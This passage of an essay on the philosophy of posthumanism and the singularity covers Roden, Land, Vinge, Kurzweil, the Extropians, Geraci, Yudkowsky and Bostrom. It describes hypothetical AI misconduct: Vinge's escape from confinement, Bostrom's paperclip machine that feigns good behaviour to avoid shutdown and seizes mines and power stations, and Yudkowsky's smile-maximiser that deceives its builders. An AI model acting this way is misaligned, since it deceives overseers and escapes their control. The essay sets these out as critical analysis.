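*Can Desire Go On Without A Body?* describes her as agreeing in general, with some reservations, but those reservations change the project a great deal. A mind that suffers, wants and feels incomplete has most of what people usually mean by an embodied life, even if it is made of metal. Her claims about thinking are also uncertain, since plenty of people have good ideas when they are comfortable, and a machine can produce something new without any sign of pain. In 1879, George Eliot had raised the separate question of whether anyone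 should want successors that feel nothing.

The argument from the Sun shows that thought must eventually leave the Earth, but not that it must leave the body, since people could travel too, like the colonists in Haldane's story about Venus. And a deadline billions of years away gives no one a reason to start now. Lyotard probably didn't mean the argument as a plan. He later retold the story as a fable, and *Lyotard’s Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe* reads that version as a warning to people of his own time to notice how their humanity was wearing away. Lyotard's book separates two kinds of "inhuman". One is the system of technical development, which keeps growing and makes people fit its needs. He wanted to protect the other kind from this system. It is something in each person that never quite fits, and he associated it with childhood, before a child can speak or behave as adults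 expect.

### When would something be posthuman?

David Roden, a British philosopher, wanted a definition that did not depend on any theory of human nature. In *Posthuman Life* (2014) he started from what he called the "Wide Human", the whole system made up of people and of the things that serve their ends. Cities, farm animals and toothbrushes all belong to it. A "wide descendant" is anything that this system produces through a technical process, directly or through earlier descendants. It may be a child, a machine or a mixture. Roden's disconnection thesis says that a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if

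(a) it has stopped belonging to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
(b) it is a wide descendant of something that has.

To stop belonging, it has to be able to pursue ends of its own and keep itself going outside the human system.

Moravec's forecasts include cases of each kind. The robot companies' space divisions would meet the definition once they redesigned themselves for their own purposes. Intelligence isn't part of the definition, so the robots that enjoy serving people would not meet it however clever they became, because they would still be working for humans. An uploaded lawyer who went on seeing clients wouldn't be posthuman either.

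Disconnection differs from succession. Roden's posthumans might leave Earth and never make contact again, with people still in charge of the planet. A superintelligence could also take over every important decision while still working for human ends. It would then be the leading intelligence without being posthuman in his sense.

Roden thought that nobody could judge such beings before they existed. Some philosophers hold that any possible mind must share certain features with ours, such as the way it experiences time. Roden replied that people don't know even their own experience well enough to say. They can tell apart two very similar shades of red side by side, but when shown one of them a minute later, they can't say which it is. If people can't grasp parts of their own experience, introspection can't establish what all minds must be like. He concluded that people could learn what posthumans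 are like only by making them or becoming them. He recognized the awkward result that people would have to take this step before they could know whether it was a mistake.

This is a good reason to distrust confident descriptions of posthuman bliss, including Clarke's assurance that higher intelligence brings more cooperation. But people can still decide, just as a man can refuse to give his house keys to a stranger he knows nothing about. Roden's own definition also gives them some information, since a disconnected being no longer serves human ends and may want the same energy and materials as people do.

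### Capital builds itself

Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, dropped the caution. He wrote in a mix of French theory, cybernetics and science fiction, and he made his argument about feedback most clearly in "Circuitries" (1992), an essay collected in *Fanged Noumena*. Wiener had mostly studied circuits that keep a system steady, as a governor does with a steam engine. In the opposite kind, an effect strengthens its own cause, as when a microphone is held too near its loudspeaker. Wiener and his followers treated this as a fault that soon destroys the machine. Land thought they had missed a third possibility, a runaway process that lasts because it keeps redesigning itself.

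He believed capitalism was such a process. Profits pay for better machines, the machines bring in larger profits, and each round changes the firms and people involved. He thought it naive to blame greed for this, since wanting more was a sign that a person had been caught up in the process. He thought intelligence would pass from humans to machines, as labour had. He compared human brains to medieval villages, "cramped and parochial places to be", and in 1992 he expected artificial intelligence to overtake them within a few decades.

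Butler's mill owners were caught in a circuit of this kind. Butler never explained how their machines would come to have aims, but Land didn't think they needed any. On his account, the circuit has a direction of its own, and humans are the material it starts from. Nietzsche's Zarathustra had told people to overcome man, but Land thought capital would do it. His *Meltdown*, a talk he gave in 1994, calls man "something for it to overcome: a problem, drag".

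In "Machinic Desire" (1993), Nick Land quoted Moravec on the theory that genes took over from clay crystals. Moravec had drawn comfort from comparing this takeover to machines succeeding humans, but Land read it as the story of a usurper, which fits the theory better.

Land's boldest statement is that the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. Taken literally, this makes the future a cause of the past, as Teilhard's Omega Point was. But a feedback process can seem to head toward a goal even though each step is caused by the one before, as when a forest fire crosses a hill because each burning tree ignites the next. Investors do respond to the future in a sense, since they pay today for profits they expect later, but they are moved by their present expectations, which may be wrong.

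Land's own timetable was wrong. "Meltdown" lists the dates at which history passes into a faster phase: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years and each later one is half as long as the one before, so infinitely many phases would fit before 2012. The next line of the talk is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The dates follow from the halving, not from events in those years, and the predicted acceleration did not happen by 2012. His looser forecast of a few decades has held up far better.

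Benjamin Noys, a critic of the position, coined the term "accelerationism" for thinkers who answered Marx's claim that capital is its own barrier by proposing, as e-flux quotes him, to "crash through this barrier by turning capitalism against itself". *The no-human future* (June 2026), an Aeon essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, distinguishes Land from two later groups who use the word. White supremacist terrorists want social collapse so that they can restore an imagined past, and the "effective accelerationists" of Silicon Valley expect machines to serve people. Land wanted neither outcome, and Lê calls his thought an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction".

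Lê finds one motive behind Land's move from the revolutionary left of the 1980s to the authoritarian right after 2000. Land wanted to cure people of the belief that reality revolves around them. He first hoped an uprising against capitalism would do this. By 1993 he thought technology would do it more thoroughly, because a superintelligence would show how limited human intelligence had always been. In the closing passage, which Science and Culture quotes in a hostile commentary, Lê writes that Land is committed to "an absolute — if inhuman — knowing of the real", and that all people can contribute is "to simply get out of the way".

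Land seems more coherent in Lê's account than in his own writing, but his motive does not support his conclusion. People can accept that the universe was not made for them and carry on living in it. Land also keeps the centre he wanted to abolish by putting machine intelligence there, which is the mistake Ferrando warned posthumanists against. He objected to seeing human features everywhere, yet he described capital as having many of them, including cunning and an enemy.

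Land did not tell people that they had a duty to build their successors. In a 1993 essay he wrote that "revolution is not a duty, but surrender". He predicted succession and was delighted by it, but in his account people are fuel for a process that does not need their agreement. This leaves it unclear why he wrote at all. In a reply, *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani accuses positions like this one of making themselves immune to reasons. If people believe only what the process makes them believe, so do Land's readers, and his books give them no grounds for thinking that he is right. Negarestani had argued earlier that being human means continually revising what "human" means by giving reasons and asking for them. That allows for enormous change, but people have to be able to defend each step to one another.

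Land has kept to his view. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a New Yorker article that the website Kritik Bakis reposted, describes a party in San Francisco where the musician Grimes asked him whether the machines could be directed towards human ends or would eat the universe. She said she felt an urge to make it all stop and "see beauty more". Land predicted that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe was more beautiful. AI might persuade her of that whether or not it was true.

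## Did the singularity writers see machine successors as humanity's purpose?

Mostly they did not. Vernor Vinge thought machine successors were likely and dangerous, and hoped people would become their own successors instead. Max More wanted individuals to improve themselves. Ray Kurzweil came closest to seeing machine successors as humanity's purpose, because he believed human beings and the universe share one purpose, the growth of intelligence. But he insisted that the beings who fulfill it will still be human.

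### Vinge's forecast

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In March 1993 he told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. *The Coming Technological Singularity* lists four ways this could happen:

- engineers build computers that are awake and more intelligent than people
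- a large computer network wakes up, together with its users, as one superhuman being
- the links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent
- biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself

Only the first would produce a successor with no people in it. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on how steadily hardware had improved. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous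 problem*. The community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Machines have therefore overtaken people at some very hard intellectual work within Vinge's range, which has four years left, but people still direct much of the research.

Vinge expected a sharp break, which he called the Singularity. He compared it to the gap between people and other animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection, which has to test new designs on living creatures. People can imagine the results instead, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same "what ifs" at far higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Vinge thought I. J. Good had correctly described runaway growth in machine intelligence but had avoided its most disturbing consequence, that such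 a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because any country that banned such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. Butler made the same argument about the mill owners. It is too strong, because competition alone does not prove that a ban would fail. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although each would have gained by carrying on alone. That ban worked partly because each could detect the other's explosions. AI research is easier to hide, so Vinge may still have been right that a ban on it would fail.

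He also doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their houses by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Five years of planning an escape would take about two and a half minutes of the masters' time. He thought building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the dangerous version.

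The result could be human extinction, but Vinge imagined something more frightening. Superhuman minds might need many components about as intelligent as a person, to run devices or handle lesser functions. Some of these might be very like us, but so dedicated to one task that in 1993 they would have been in a mental hospital. He recalled Good's rule that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. He liked it but admitted it was hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it.

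### Becoming our own successors

Vinge saw no way to prevent the Singularity, but he thought people might influence how it began. He wanted researchers to work more on "intelligence amplification", using computers to make people more intelligent. He thought this would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, giving people computer access wherever they went, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool. More distant projects included connecting electronics to the optic nerve and giving animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains were forming.

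Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a clearly safer route, but he concluded that it was not. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People also carry millions of years of evolved aggression, so a being built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. These doubts matter for anyone who would rather see humans transformed than replaced, because a successor with human ancestors would not necessarily be humane.

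Even so, when Vinge asked what people should want if they could have anything, he answered that "humans themselves would become their own successors". Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps even allowed to think they were the masters. But the minds of those who changed would have to keep growing if they were to live for ever, because a mind that never grows would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years. As they grew, they might eventually feel little sympathy for the people they used to be. Vinge also thought that if minds could copy and merge parts of themselves, the new era would be too strange for ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume that each of us is a separate and fairly stable self.

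Vinge therefore predicted succession but approved of only some forms of it. He thought the people who set it in motion have some responsibility for how it turns out, but he never suggested that they exist to bring it about.

### The universe wakes up

Kurzweil, an American inventor, began studying technology trends to time his inventions, since most inventions fail by arriving too early or too late. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that within a century humans would no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet. He immediately took this back, because its truth "depends on how we define human".

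Six years later, Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, placed this prediction in a history of the universe with six epochs. Each stores and processes information in a new way:

1. Physics and chemistry: atoms hold information in their structure.
2. Biology: living things record it in DNA.
3. Brains: animals hold it in patterns of nerve cells.
4. Technology: people put it into hardware and software.
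5. Merger: human intelligence combines with technology.
6. The universe wakes up: intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to think with.

In this scheme, evolution uses the products of one epoch to create the next, as when DNA produced animals with brains and brains produced technology. The process also speeds up. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. With ten doublings in a century, the twenty-first century would bring about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as much progress as the twentieth.

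Kurzweil supported this with a chart of important events and the time from each to the next. By his dates, the gap shrinks from two billion years, between the first life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The events fall close to a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. He knew that readers might suspect him of choosing convenient events, so he added fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. These lists help less than they seem to, because modern people drew up all of them and know recent history in far more detail than the history of cells. Kurzweil's own list also follows only the branch of life that leads to us, through mammals, primates and apes, and the same chart for sharks would show no such acceleration.

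In Kurzweil's last epoch, the intelligence that began on Earth turns "dumb" matter into computers as it expands. He reported an estimate that a computer made from the whole universe could perform about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second, though he thought a ten-thousandth of the available mass and energy would be plenty. If nothing can travel faster than light, filling the universe will take billions of years. If there is a way round that limit, he thought our descendants could finish by the end of the twenty-second century, and he was willing to bet on it. He believed they would have the universe to themselves, because any older civilisation should have spread already and we see no sign of one.

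### A purpose for everything

Kurzweil called this outcome the destiny of the universe. In *The Singularity*, a talk from the early 2000s, he said that the merger of human and machine intelligence was "what human civilization is all about", and that wanting to stop with humans as they are was misplaced nostalgia. He was more hesitant when an interviewer asked whether expanding intelligence was an end in itself. In *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil (2003) replied that this was like asking about the purpose of life, and that "I suppose you could say" it was. By 2005 he was more definite, writing that the purpose of our lives is to create and appreciate ever greater knowledge, and that the universe has the same purpose.

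He therefore made all three claims, that successors will come, that this will be good, and that it serves humanity's purpose. But he saw that purpose as knowledge and new kinds of being as a way to gain more of it, so a person could also pursue it by teaching in a school.

This is a reasonable view about how to live, and Kurzweil offered it as his personal philosophy. His extension of it to the universe is harder to defend. He argued that evolution moves towards greater complexity, intelligence, beauty and love, but natural selection does not generally favour these qualities, as tapeworms show. The universe could not have adopted the purpose for itself either, since by his own account it has not yet woken up, and he named no one else who might have given it one. Clarke's idea that people were supposed to build God has the same problem, because a God who does not yet exist could not have given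 them that purpose.

Kurzweil's talk of destiny also seems to conflict with his statement that the fate of the universe is "a decision yet to be made". He probably meant that intelligence is certain to spread but that what it does afterward is undecided. If so, people alive now have no say in whether it spreads, which is the part that affects them.

### What has to carry over?

Moravec expected robots to inherit the universe as humanity's children, whereas Kurzweil thought people would merge with machines and take part in that future themselves. He expected the merger to begin with medical devices, such as the implants that already helped deaf people and patients with Parkinson's disease. Later, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons, first to create virtual reality from inside the nervous system and then to help people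 remember and think. In its description of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), his publisher presents merging and human-level computers by 2029 as the vision he is known for. Merging was also the second of the two futures Sam Altman offered in 2017.

"Merger" is an odd word for the result, because the biological part of a person's intelligence would become a tiny fraction of the whole. Kurzweil expected the machine part to at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same. If the two started equal, after thirty years the machine part would be at least 2³⁰, or more than a billion, times as powerful as the brain. Kurzweil accepted this, and asked whether people would by then still associate their consciousness with the biological part.

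On Kurzweil's simplest definition, machines that come out of human civilisation are human, "even if they are not biological". Humanity would therefore count as surviving if an unfriendly machine killed everyone. Kurzweil also warned that intelligent machines might not stay friendly, and that nobody yet knew how to guarantee that they would share human values, despite proposals such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's for "friendly AI".

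He also proposed that our drive to go beyond our limits is what makes us human. This definition excludes many people, since someone content to tend a garden is as human as an astronaut. It is also too broad, because explorers from another planet might have the same drive.

Kurzweil then challenged anyone who disagreed to say where humanity stops. He argued that someone with an artificial heart is still human, that someone with ten tiny robots in the brain is too, and that it would be silly to set the limit at 650 million robots. He is right that there is no sharp boundary, but gradual changes can still add up to a real difference, as they do between day and night.

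A better answer would begin with whether an individual person survives being copied or gradually replaced, and Kurzweil was unusually frank about how hard that question is. He would object if somebody told him that a perfect copy had made his old body and brain unnecessary, because the copy is somebody else. Yet replacing his brain a little at a time, as in Moravec's operation, would produce the same result, so it seems to end his life too, without anyone noticing. But the body constantly replaces its own molecules, and nobody thinks this kills us. Kurzweil left the puzzle unsolved and continued to believe that he was a pattern that persists through such changes.

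The comparison with molecules supports Kurzweil only while the pattern stays roughly the same, and the merger is supposed to change it beyond recognition. He could reply that a woman of fifty remembers little of what she thought at five and wants quite different things, but growing up did not destroy her. This is a good reply, and it suggests that a person could survive enormous changes if their memories and attachments carried over at each stage and they could understand and agree to the next one. A slow merger might meet those conditions. If people's minds doubled in power every year, they might not have time to decide whether they liked what they were becoming.

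Someone must also be there to experience the result. Kurzweil agreed, writing that a world without conscious experience might as well not exist. But he held that no objective test can show whether anything is conscious. He expected people to accept machines as conscious because they would be funny, emotional and persuasive, and he admitted that this was a prediction about politics and psychology. If machines convinced everybody that they were conscious but were not, the universe would fill with the mute discussions George Eliot imagined, and nobody would know that the machines experienced nothing.

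People who refused to merge would be replaced instead of becoming successors themselves, though they might live comfortably. Kurzweil thought the machines would seem to them like devoted servants, but would use only a trivial part of their intelligence to meet human needs. In his 1999 forecast for the end of the 21st century, people without implants cannot take a meaningful part in conversation with those who have them.

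### Self-transformation as a personal project

The Extropians, a mostly Californian movement of the late 1980s and 1990s, cared more about what individuals might do with their own lives. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to Los Angeles, started the magazine *Extropy* with the lawyer Tom Bell in 1988 and later helped found the Extropy Institute. They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. It meant a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve.

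More's "Principles of Extropy" recommended self-transformation, meaning continual intellectual, moral and physical improvement through thought, experiment and technology. He also valued self-direction and an open society. Most early Extropians were libertarians who disliked anyone telling others how to live, so a duty to the species would have been out of place. Kurzweil describes More as setting humanity the goal of transcendence through technology "steered by human values". More's principles mention progress for the species but let individuals choose whether and how to pursue it. More also wrote that the world did not need "another totalistic dogma".

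Like Clarke, More quoted Nietzsche's line about man as a rope between animal and overman. He used it to encourage people to overcome their own limits, which seems closer to Nietzsche's meaning than Clarke's application of it to machines. He also worried that people who expected the Singularity would wait for it to solve their problems.

An Extropian can therefore want to become posthuman without thinking that humanity would fail if everyone declined. But even if each person is free to decline, other people's choices can make it hard to do so. If employers come to prefer enhanced workers, those who would rather stay as they are will have to change or go without a job, as Butler's mill owners had to buy looms.

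The Australian writer Damien Broderick published one of the first popular books on the singularity, *The Spike*, in 1997, and revised it in 2001. The title refers to a graph of technological change that climbs until it looks vertical. Broderick examined how such rapid change might affect every part of life within a few decades. The book was mainly a forecast, and he did not present the Spike as something people owed to the universe.

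### Heaven by other means

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, thought that some of these forecasts had a much older source. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) he argued that Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation. He found the same main elements in both:

- the writers feel out of place in a world where the wrong things prevail
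- they expect a new and perfect world to replace it soon
- they expect people to receive purified bodies so that they can live there

The ancient writers often hoped to escape persecution or foreign rule, while Moravec and Kurzweil hope to escape the body, which they see as slow, forgetful and bound to die. Paul told the Corinthians that the dead would be raised imperishable, and Moravec promised people new bodies and backup copies. The ancient writers took God as the guarantee of a new world, but Moravec and Kurzweil rely on evolution and faster computers.

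Geraci mainly worked by closely comparing the roboticists' popular books with the religious texts. He also spent time among researchers at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, and studied users of the virtual world Second Life, some of whom hoped to live in such a place permanently. He thought these promises helped robotics win prestige and money.

In a dialogue with Bill Gates in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says that "we need a new religion", though without a charismatic leader. Gates suggests a charismatic computer. When Gates asks whether this religion has a God, Kurzweil answers, "Not yet, but there will be", once the universe is saturated with intelligence. Elsewhere he describes freeing thought from biology as an essentially spiritual undertaking.

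Geraci's pattern fits Vinge much less well. Vinge expected the old world to end soon, but he did not promise that the new one would be better, and he would have been more comfortable watching from a thousand years away. The pattern is also rather easy to match. Someone waiting for a hip replacement is unhappy with their body and looks forward to a better life with an improved one, though without expecting the universe to wake up.

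Kurzweil had already answered a similar charge from the writer George Gilder, who had called his views a substitute for lost religious faith. Kurzweil replied that he had not been looking for a faith and had come to his views by trying to time his inventions. That may be true, but neither a forecast's origin nor its resemblance to a religious one shows whether it is correct. Whether computers will match the brain is a question about computers and brains, which Geraci's cultural comparison could not settle.

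The comparison is more useful for identifying claims that rest on hope rather than evidence. Data on the price of computing might support a date for human-level machines, but they cannot show that the machines will be loving or that humanity is meant to improve the lifeless matter of the universe. Kurzweil's dates may also reflect hope, since they fall within the lifetime he could expect. He was born in 1948, and by 2005 he was taking supplements and changing his diet in the hope of surviving until technology could keep him alive indefinitely.

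## Why did some singularity writers turn against the idea?

Some singularity writers stopped believing that a more intelligent being would also be a better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who wrote about AI, changed his mind most completely. As a teenager he wanted to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible and trusted it to work out what was right. Within about seven years he came to think that a superintelligence would probably destroy everything people care about unless its builders first learned how to give it good aims. Nick Bostrom worked out much of the theory behind this fear, though he later gave more weight to nonhuman minds.

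### The interim meaning of life

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalled reading in a library book by Vernor Vinge that the world would "pass beyond our understanding", and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, in November 1996, when he was seventeen, he published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on his website. He argued that people's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than themselves, and that any problems beyond that were not theirs to solve. His announcement of the essay, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), promised readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

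Arthur C. Clarke wrote that our role "may be" to create God. Yudkowsky (1999) dropped the "may be" in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*. "Our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors", he wrote, and he gave every other technological species in the universe the same role. He argued that hardly anyone would deny that something smarter than humans might appear within a few million years, and that anyone who accepts this may as well accept that technology will produce it within a lifetime, unless people blow themselves up first. This argument concerns when successors will arrive, and gives no reason to think that producing them is humanity's role.

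Yudkowsky's reason came from a theory about goals, which he explained in a mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996). A man crosses the room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow his nose, and blows his nose to stop an itch. Most such chains end in a desire that evolution or upbringing happened to give us, and Yudkowsky thought these desires had no justification. He defined the meaning of life as a goal that justifies itself, much as a First Cause needs no earlier cause. He thought any mind that questioned all its goals would arrive at the idea of such a goal. He could not find the goal himself, so his interim goal was to bring about minds that could. He predicted that these "Powers" would be ethical and would not kill us. But he wrote that if our lives turned out to have no objective meaning, then ethically speaking he didn't care "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

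The fact that we can imagine a self-justifying goal does not show that one exists, since we can also imagine a largest whole number, and there isn't one. The chain of reasons that starts with the tissue may end with a person who wants the itch to stop.

In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky kept his theory but withdrew his reassurance that the Powers would be ethical. He admitted that he had used the word without having "the faintest idea" what it meant, and that the ultimate good might require taking everybody apart. He thought our fate depended on whether superintelligences would need our atoms, whether they would value us, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed atoms and didn't value humans, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question.

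He remained confident that such a mind would act on the truth, because "questions of morality are questions of truth". He thought any arbitrary goals that programmers had given it would fade as it became more intelligent, and would not come back. He gave an 85 per cent chance that rational goals were certain to prevail beyond some level of intelligence. He also warned programmers not to try to make their own goals last in a superintelligence, which he called "incredibly dangerous", but a few years later he was urging them to do something very similar.

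He did not want people to die. In *Dreams of Transcendence* (1999) he hoped for "endless growth for every human being". But he was prepared to accept their deaths if a superintelligence concluded that people should die.

### An argument that cancels out

Yudkowsky later set out where he thought he had gone wrong, in a series of blog posts that now appear on the forum LessWrong. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) reconstructs an argument he had worked out in 1997, which runs roughly as follows. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so

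expected value of an action = *p* × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

Yudkowsky argued that people should act as if life has a meaning, because if it has none, nothing they do matters. Philosophers have failed for 2,500 years to agree on what that meaning is, so he thought people needed a superintelligence to find it. He anticipated the objection that the superintelligence could wipe out humanity. He replied that either that would be right, or nothing is right, in which case building the machine can't be wrong.

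The arithmetic is correct, but he had left out a possibility. In a 1999 message, *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Dan Fabulich pointed out to him that some goals "have value to the agent and not to anyone else". A mother who wants her children to live has a real goal, even if no argument could make every possible mind share it. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance to a meaning that binds every mind, 30 per cent to nothing mattering at all, and 60 per cent to things mattering only to particular beings such as us. Say that building the machine is worth 100 in the first case, and that in the last it kills everyone, at a cost of 100. Then

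0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × (−100) = −50

The possibility that nothing matters still makes no difference to the choice, but building the machine is now a terrible bet. Nobody can decide whether to build it without first asking what it would do to people.

By 2008 Yudkowsky had reached a similar diagnosis. He had thought "should" would compel any mind that understood it, and had assumed without noticing that this was what people mean by "right". He also blamed a double standard: he had asked whether he was allowed to believe what he liked, but whether he was forced to believe what he didn't. And he had been in a hurry, because he feared people would build nanotechnology weapons before they built a superintelligence.

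He warned that he was relying on memory, and said that rereading his old work would be too painful. But his surviving messages from the 1990s support the main points of his account.

### A question about one donor

In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build a superintelligence. That year, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he realized that some people might not want an AI to kill them even if life was meaningless. His theory implied that in a meaningless world it would not be particularly right to respect their wishes. But people who expected their wishes to be ignored would already have good reason to oppose his project. They might include Brian Atkins, who was funding it and would probably want to live.

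Yudkowsky treated this as a small hole in an otherwise perfect theory and began to design a "fallback morality" to patch it. He later thought the work itself mattered much more than his reasons for it. It made him ask for the first time how a programmer would put a morality into a machine, without assuming that the machine would find one for itself. LessWrong's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates his whole change of mind to roughly 2000 to 2003.

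The work Yudkowsky had planned as a patch became his main project. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he treated benevolence as a matter of design and tried to describe a mind that would have it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he turned to what a benevolent machine should aim for. He wanted the machine to predict what people would want, in a phrase quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would then act on the wishes that converged, rather than on its programmers' own moral opinions. A man who reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is water, would want somebody to stop him, and Yudkowsky hoped a machine could do something similar for humanity.

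Nobody knew how to write such a program, and people might want conflicting things however much they learned. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Still, it shows how far he had moved since 1996, when he wanted the superintelligence to judge what should become of humanity. He now wanted that decision to depend on human wishes. The proposal does not forbid successors, since better-informed people might decide they wanted some.

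### The paperclip machine

Bostrom named the general principle the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will". The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that a being wants for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at a right angle and moving along one takes you no distance along the other.

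The hopeful view of succession often relies on an argument like this:

1. People will build machines far more intelligent than themselves.
2. Those machines will know better than people what is good.
3. Whoever knows what is good will pursue it.
4. The machines will therefore make the world better.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, the third step fails, even if the first two are correct. Yudkowsky had relied on that step in the 1990s, and Clarke had relied on something like it when he promised that higher intelligence would bring more cooperation.

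Bostrom's usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it starts in a factory that makes a million a day. It ranks plans by how many paperclips it expects from each, so it prefers a redesigned factory that makes a billion. Taking over the world's mines and power stations would produce far more, so it will do that once it can succeed, even though it doesn't hate anyone. It expects its owners to switch it off if they see what it is planning, so it behaves well until they no longer can. It might understand moral philosophy better than any philosopher, and it would use that knowledge to predict what people will object to.

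The machine could also rewrite its own goal, and in 1998 Yudkowsky would have expected it to, because wanting paperclips is so arbitrary. But it would judge that change by how many paperclips would result. A version of itself that cared about justice would make fewer, so it would leave the goal alone. Yudkowsky had assumed that a superintelligence could choose its goals before it wanted anything.

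This shows only that such a machine is possible, and no sensible company would build one on purpose. Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued about how somebody might build one by accident. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then value it. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill space with microscopic smiley faces. In a passage quoted in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard objected that a machine better than people at reading expressions would not be fooled by tiny pictures. He was right that it could tell the pictures from happy people, but it would also have to care which of them it produced. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky imagined a machine that first makes real people smile, so that its builders believe the method works.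 It turns to smiley faces only once it is clever enough to make them in vast numbers.

Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* shows that the two men agreed on more than their tone suggests. He too separated a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. Neither expected a machine to have the right motives just by being intelligent, but they disagreed about how hard it would be for engineers to supply them.

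### What one missing value could cost

Getting most of the motive right might not be enough. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagined minds that have every human value except one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might enjoy the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether it had done either. A third might make real discoveries but not be conscious, so it couldn't enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether this was possible.

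An intelligent being would not necessarily get bored. A mind has to try new things to learn anything, but trying them is useful only while it might turn up something better. Someone who moves to a new town and cares only about good food could try ten restaurants and then eat at the best one for life. Most people would get tired of it, because evolution gave them a taste for novelty for its own sake, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why other minds should share that taste.

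He said he would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, and he thought the future would look like that if things went well. But something would have to want a rich and surprising future and work for it, and as far as he could tell, that wish existed only in human brains. People who propose not to steer the future, out of respect for other kinds of mind, are therefore relying on a human value that the future might not contain.

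*On the fragility of values*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes leaving a value out from adding one. A machine that wanted everything people want, plus some unrelated thing, could still produce a good world if it could satisfy both. On this view, human values are fairly robust once somebody has spelled them out, and the danger is in spelling them out wrongly. One reader responded that people produce a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to, so a machine might produce good things without aiming at them. But people emit carbon dioxide because they burn fuel to get things they want, and it is hard to see how making paperclips would require friendship in the same way.

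Yudkowsky claimed that a future without a detailed inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing of worth, but his examples support only a much weaker claim. He said that a full defence would draw on about three-quarters of what he had written for the blog, and he did not give one there.

### A rich world with nobody in it

Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) describes how the future could go badly even if nobody builds a machine with a foolish goal. He imagines a population of uploaded minds that can copy themselves quickly. The minds that earn most can afford the most copies, so their kind soon becomes the majority. In one of his scenarios, uploads save money by handing over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, until what remains is no longer conscious. In another, they stay conscious but do nothing except work, because joking, dancing and falling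 in love take time that their competitors spend earning.

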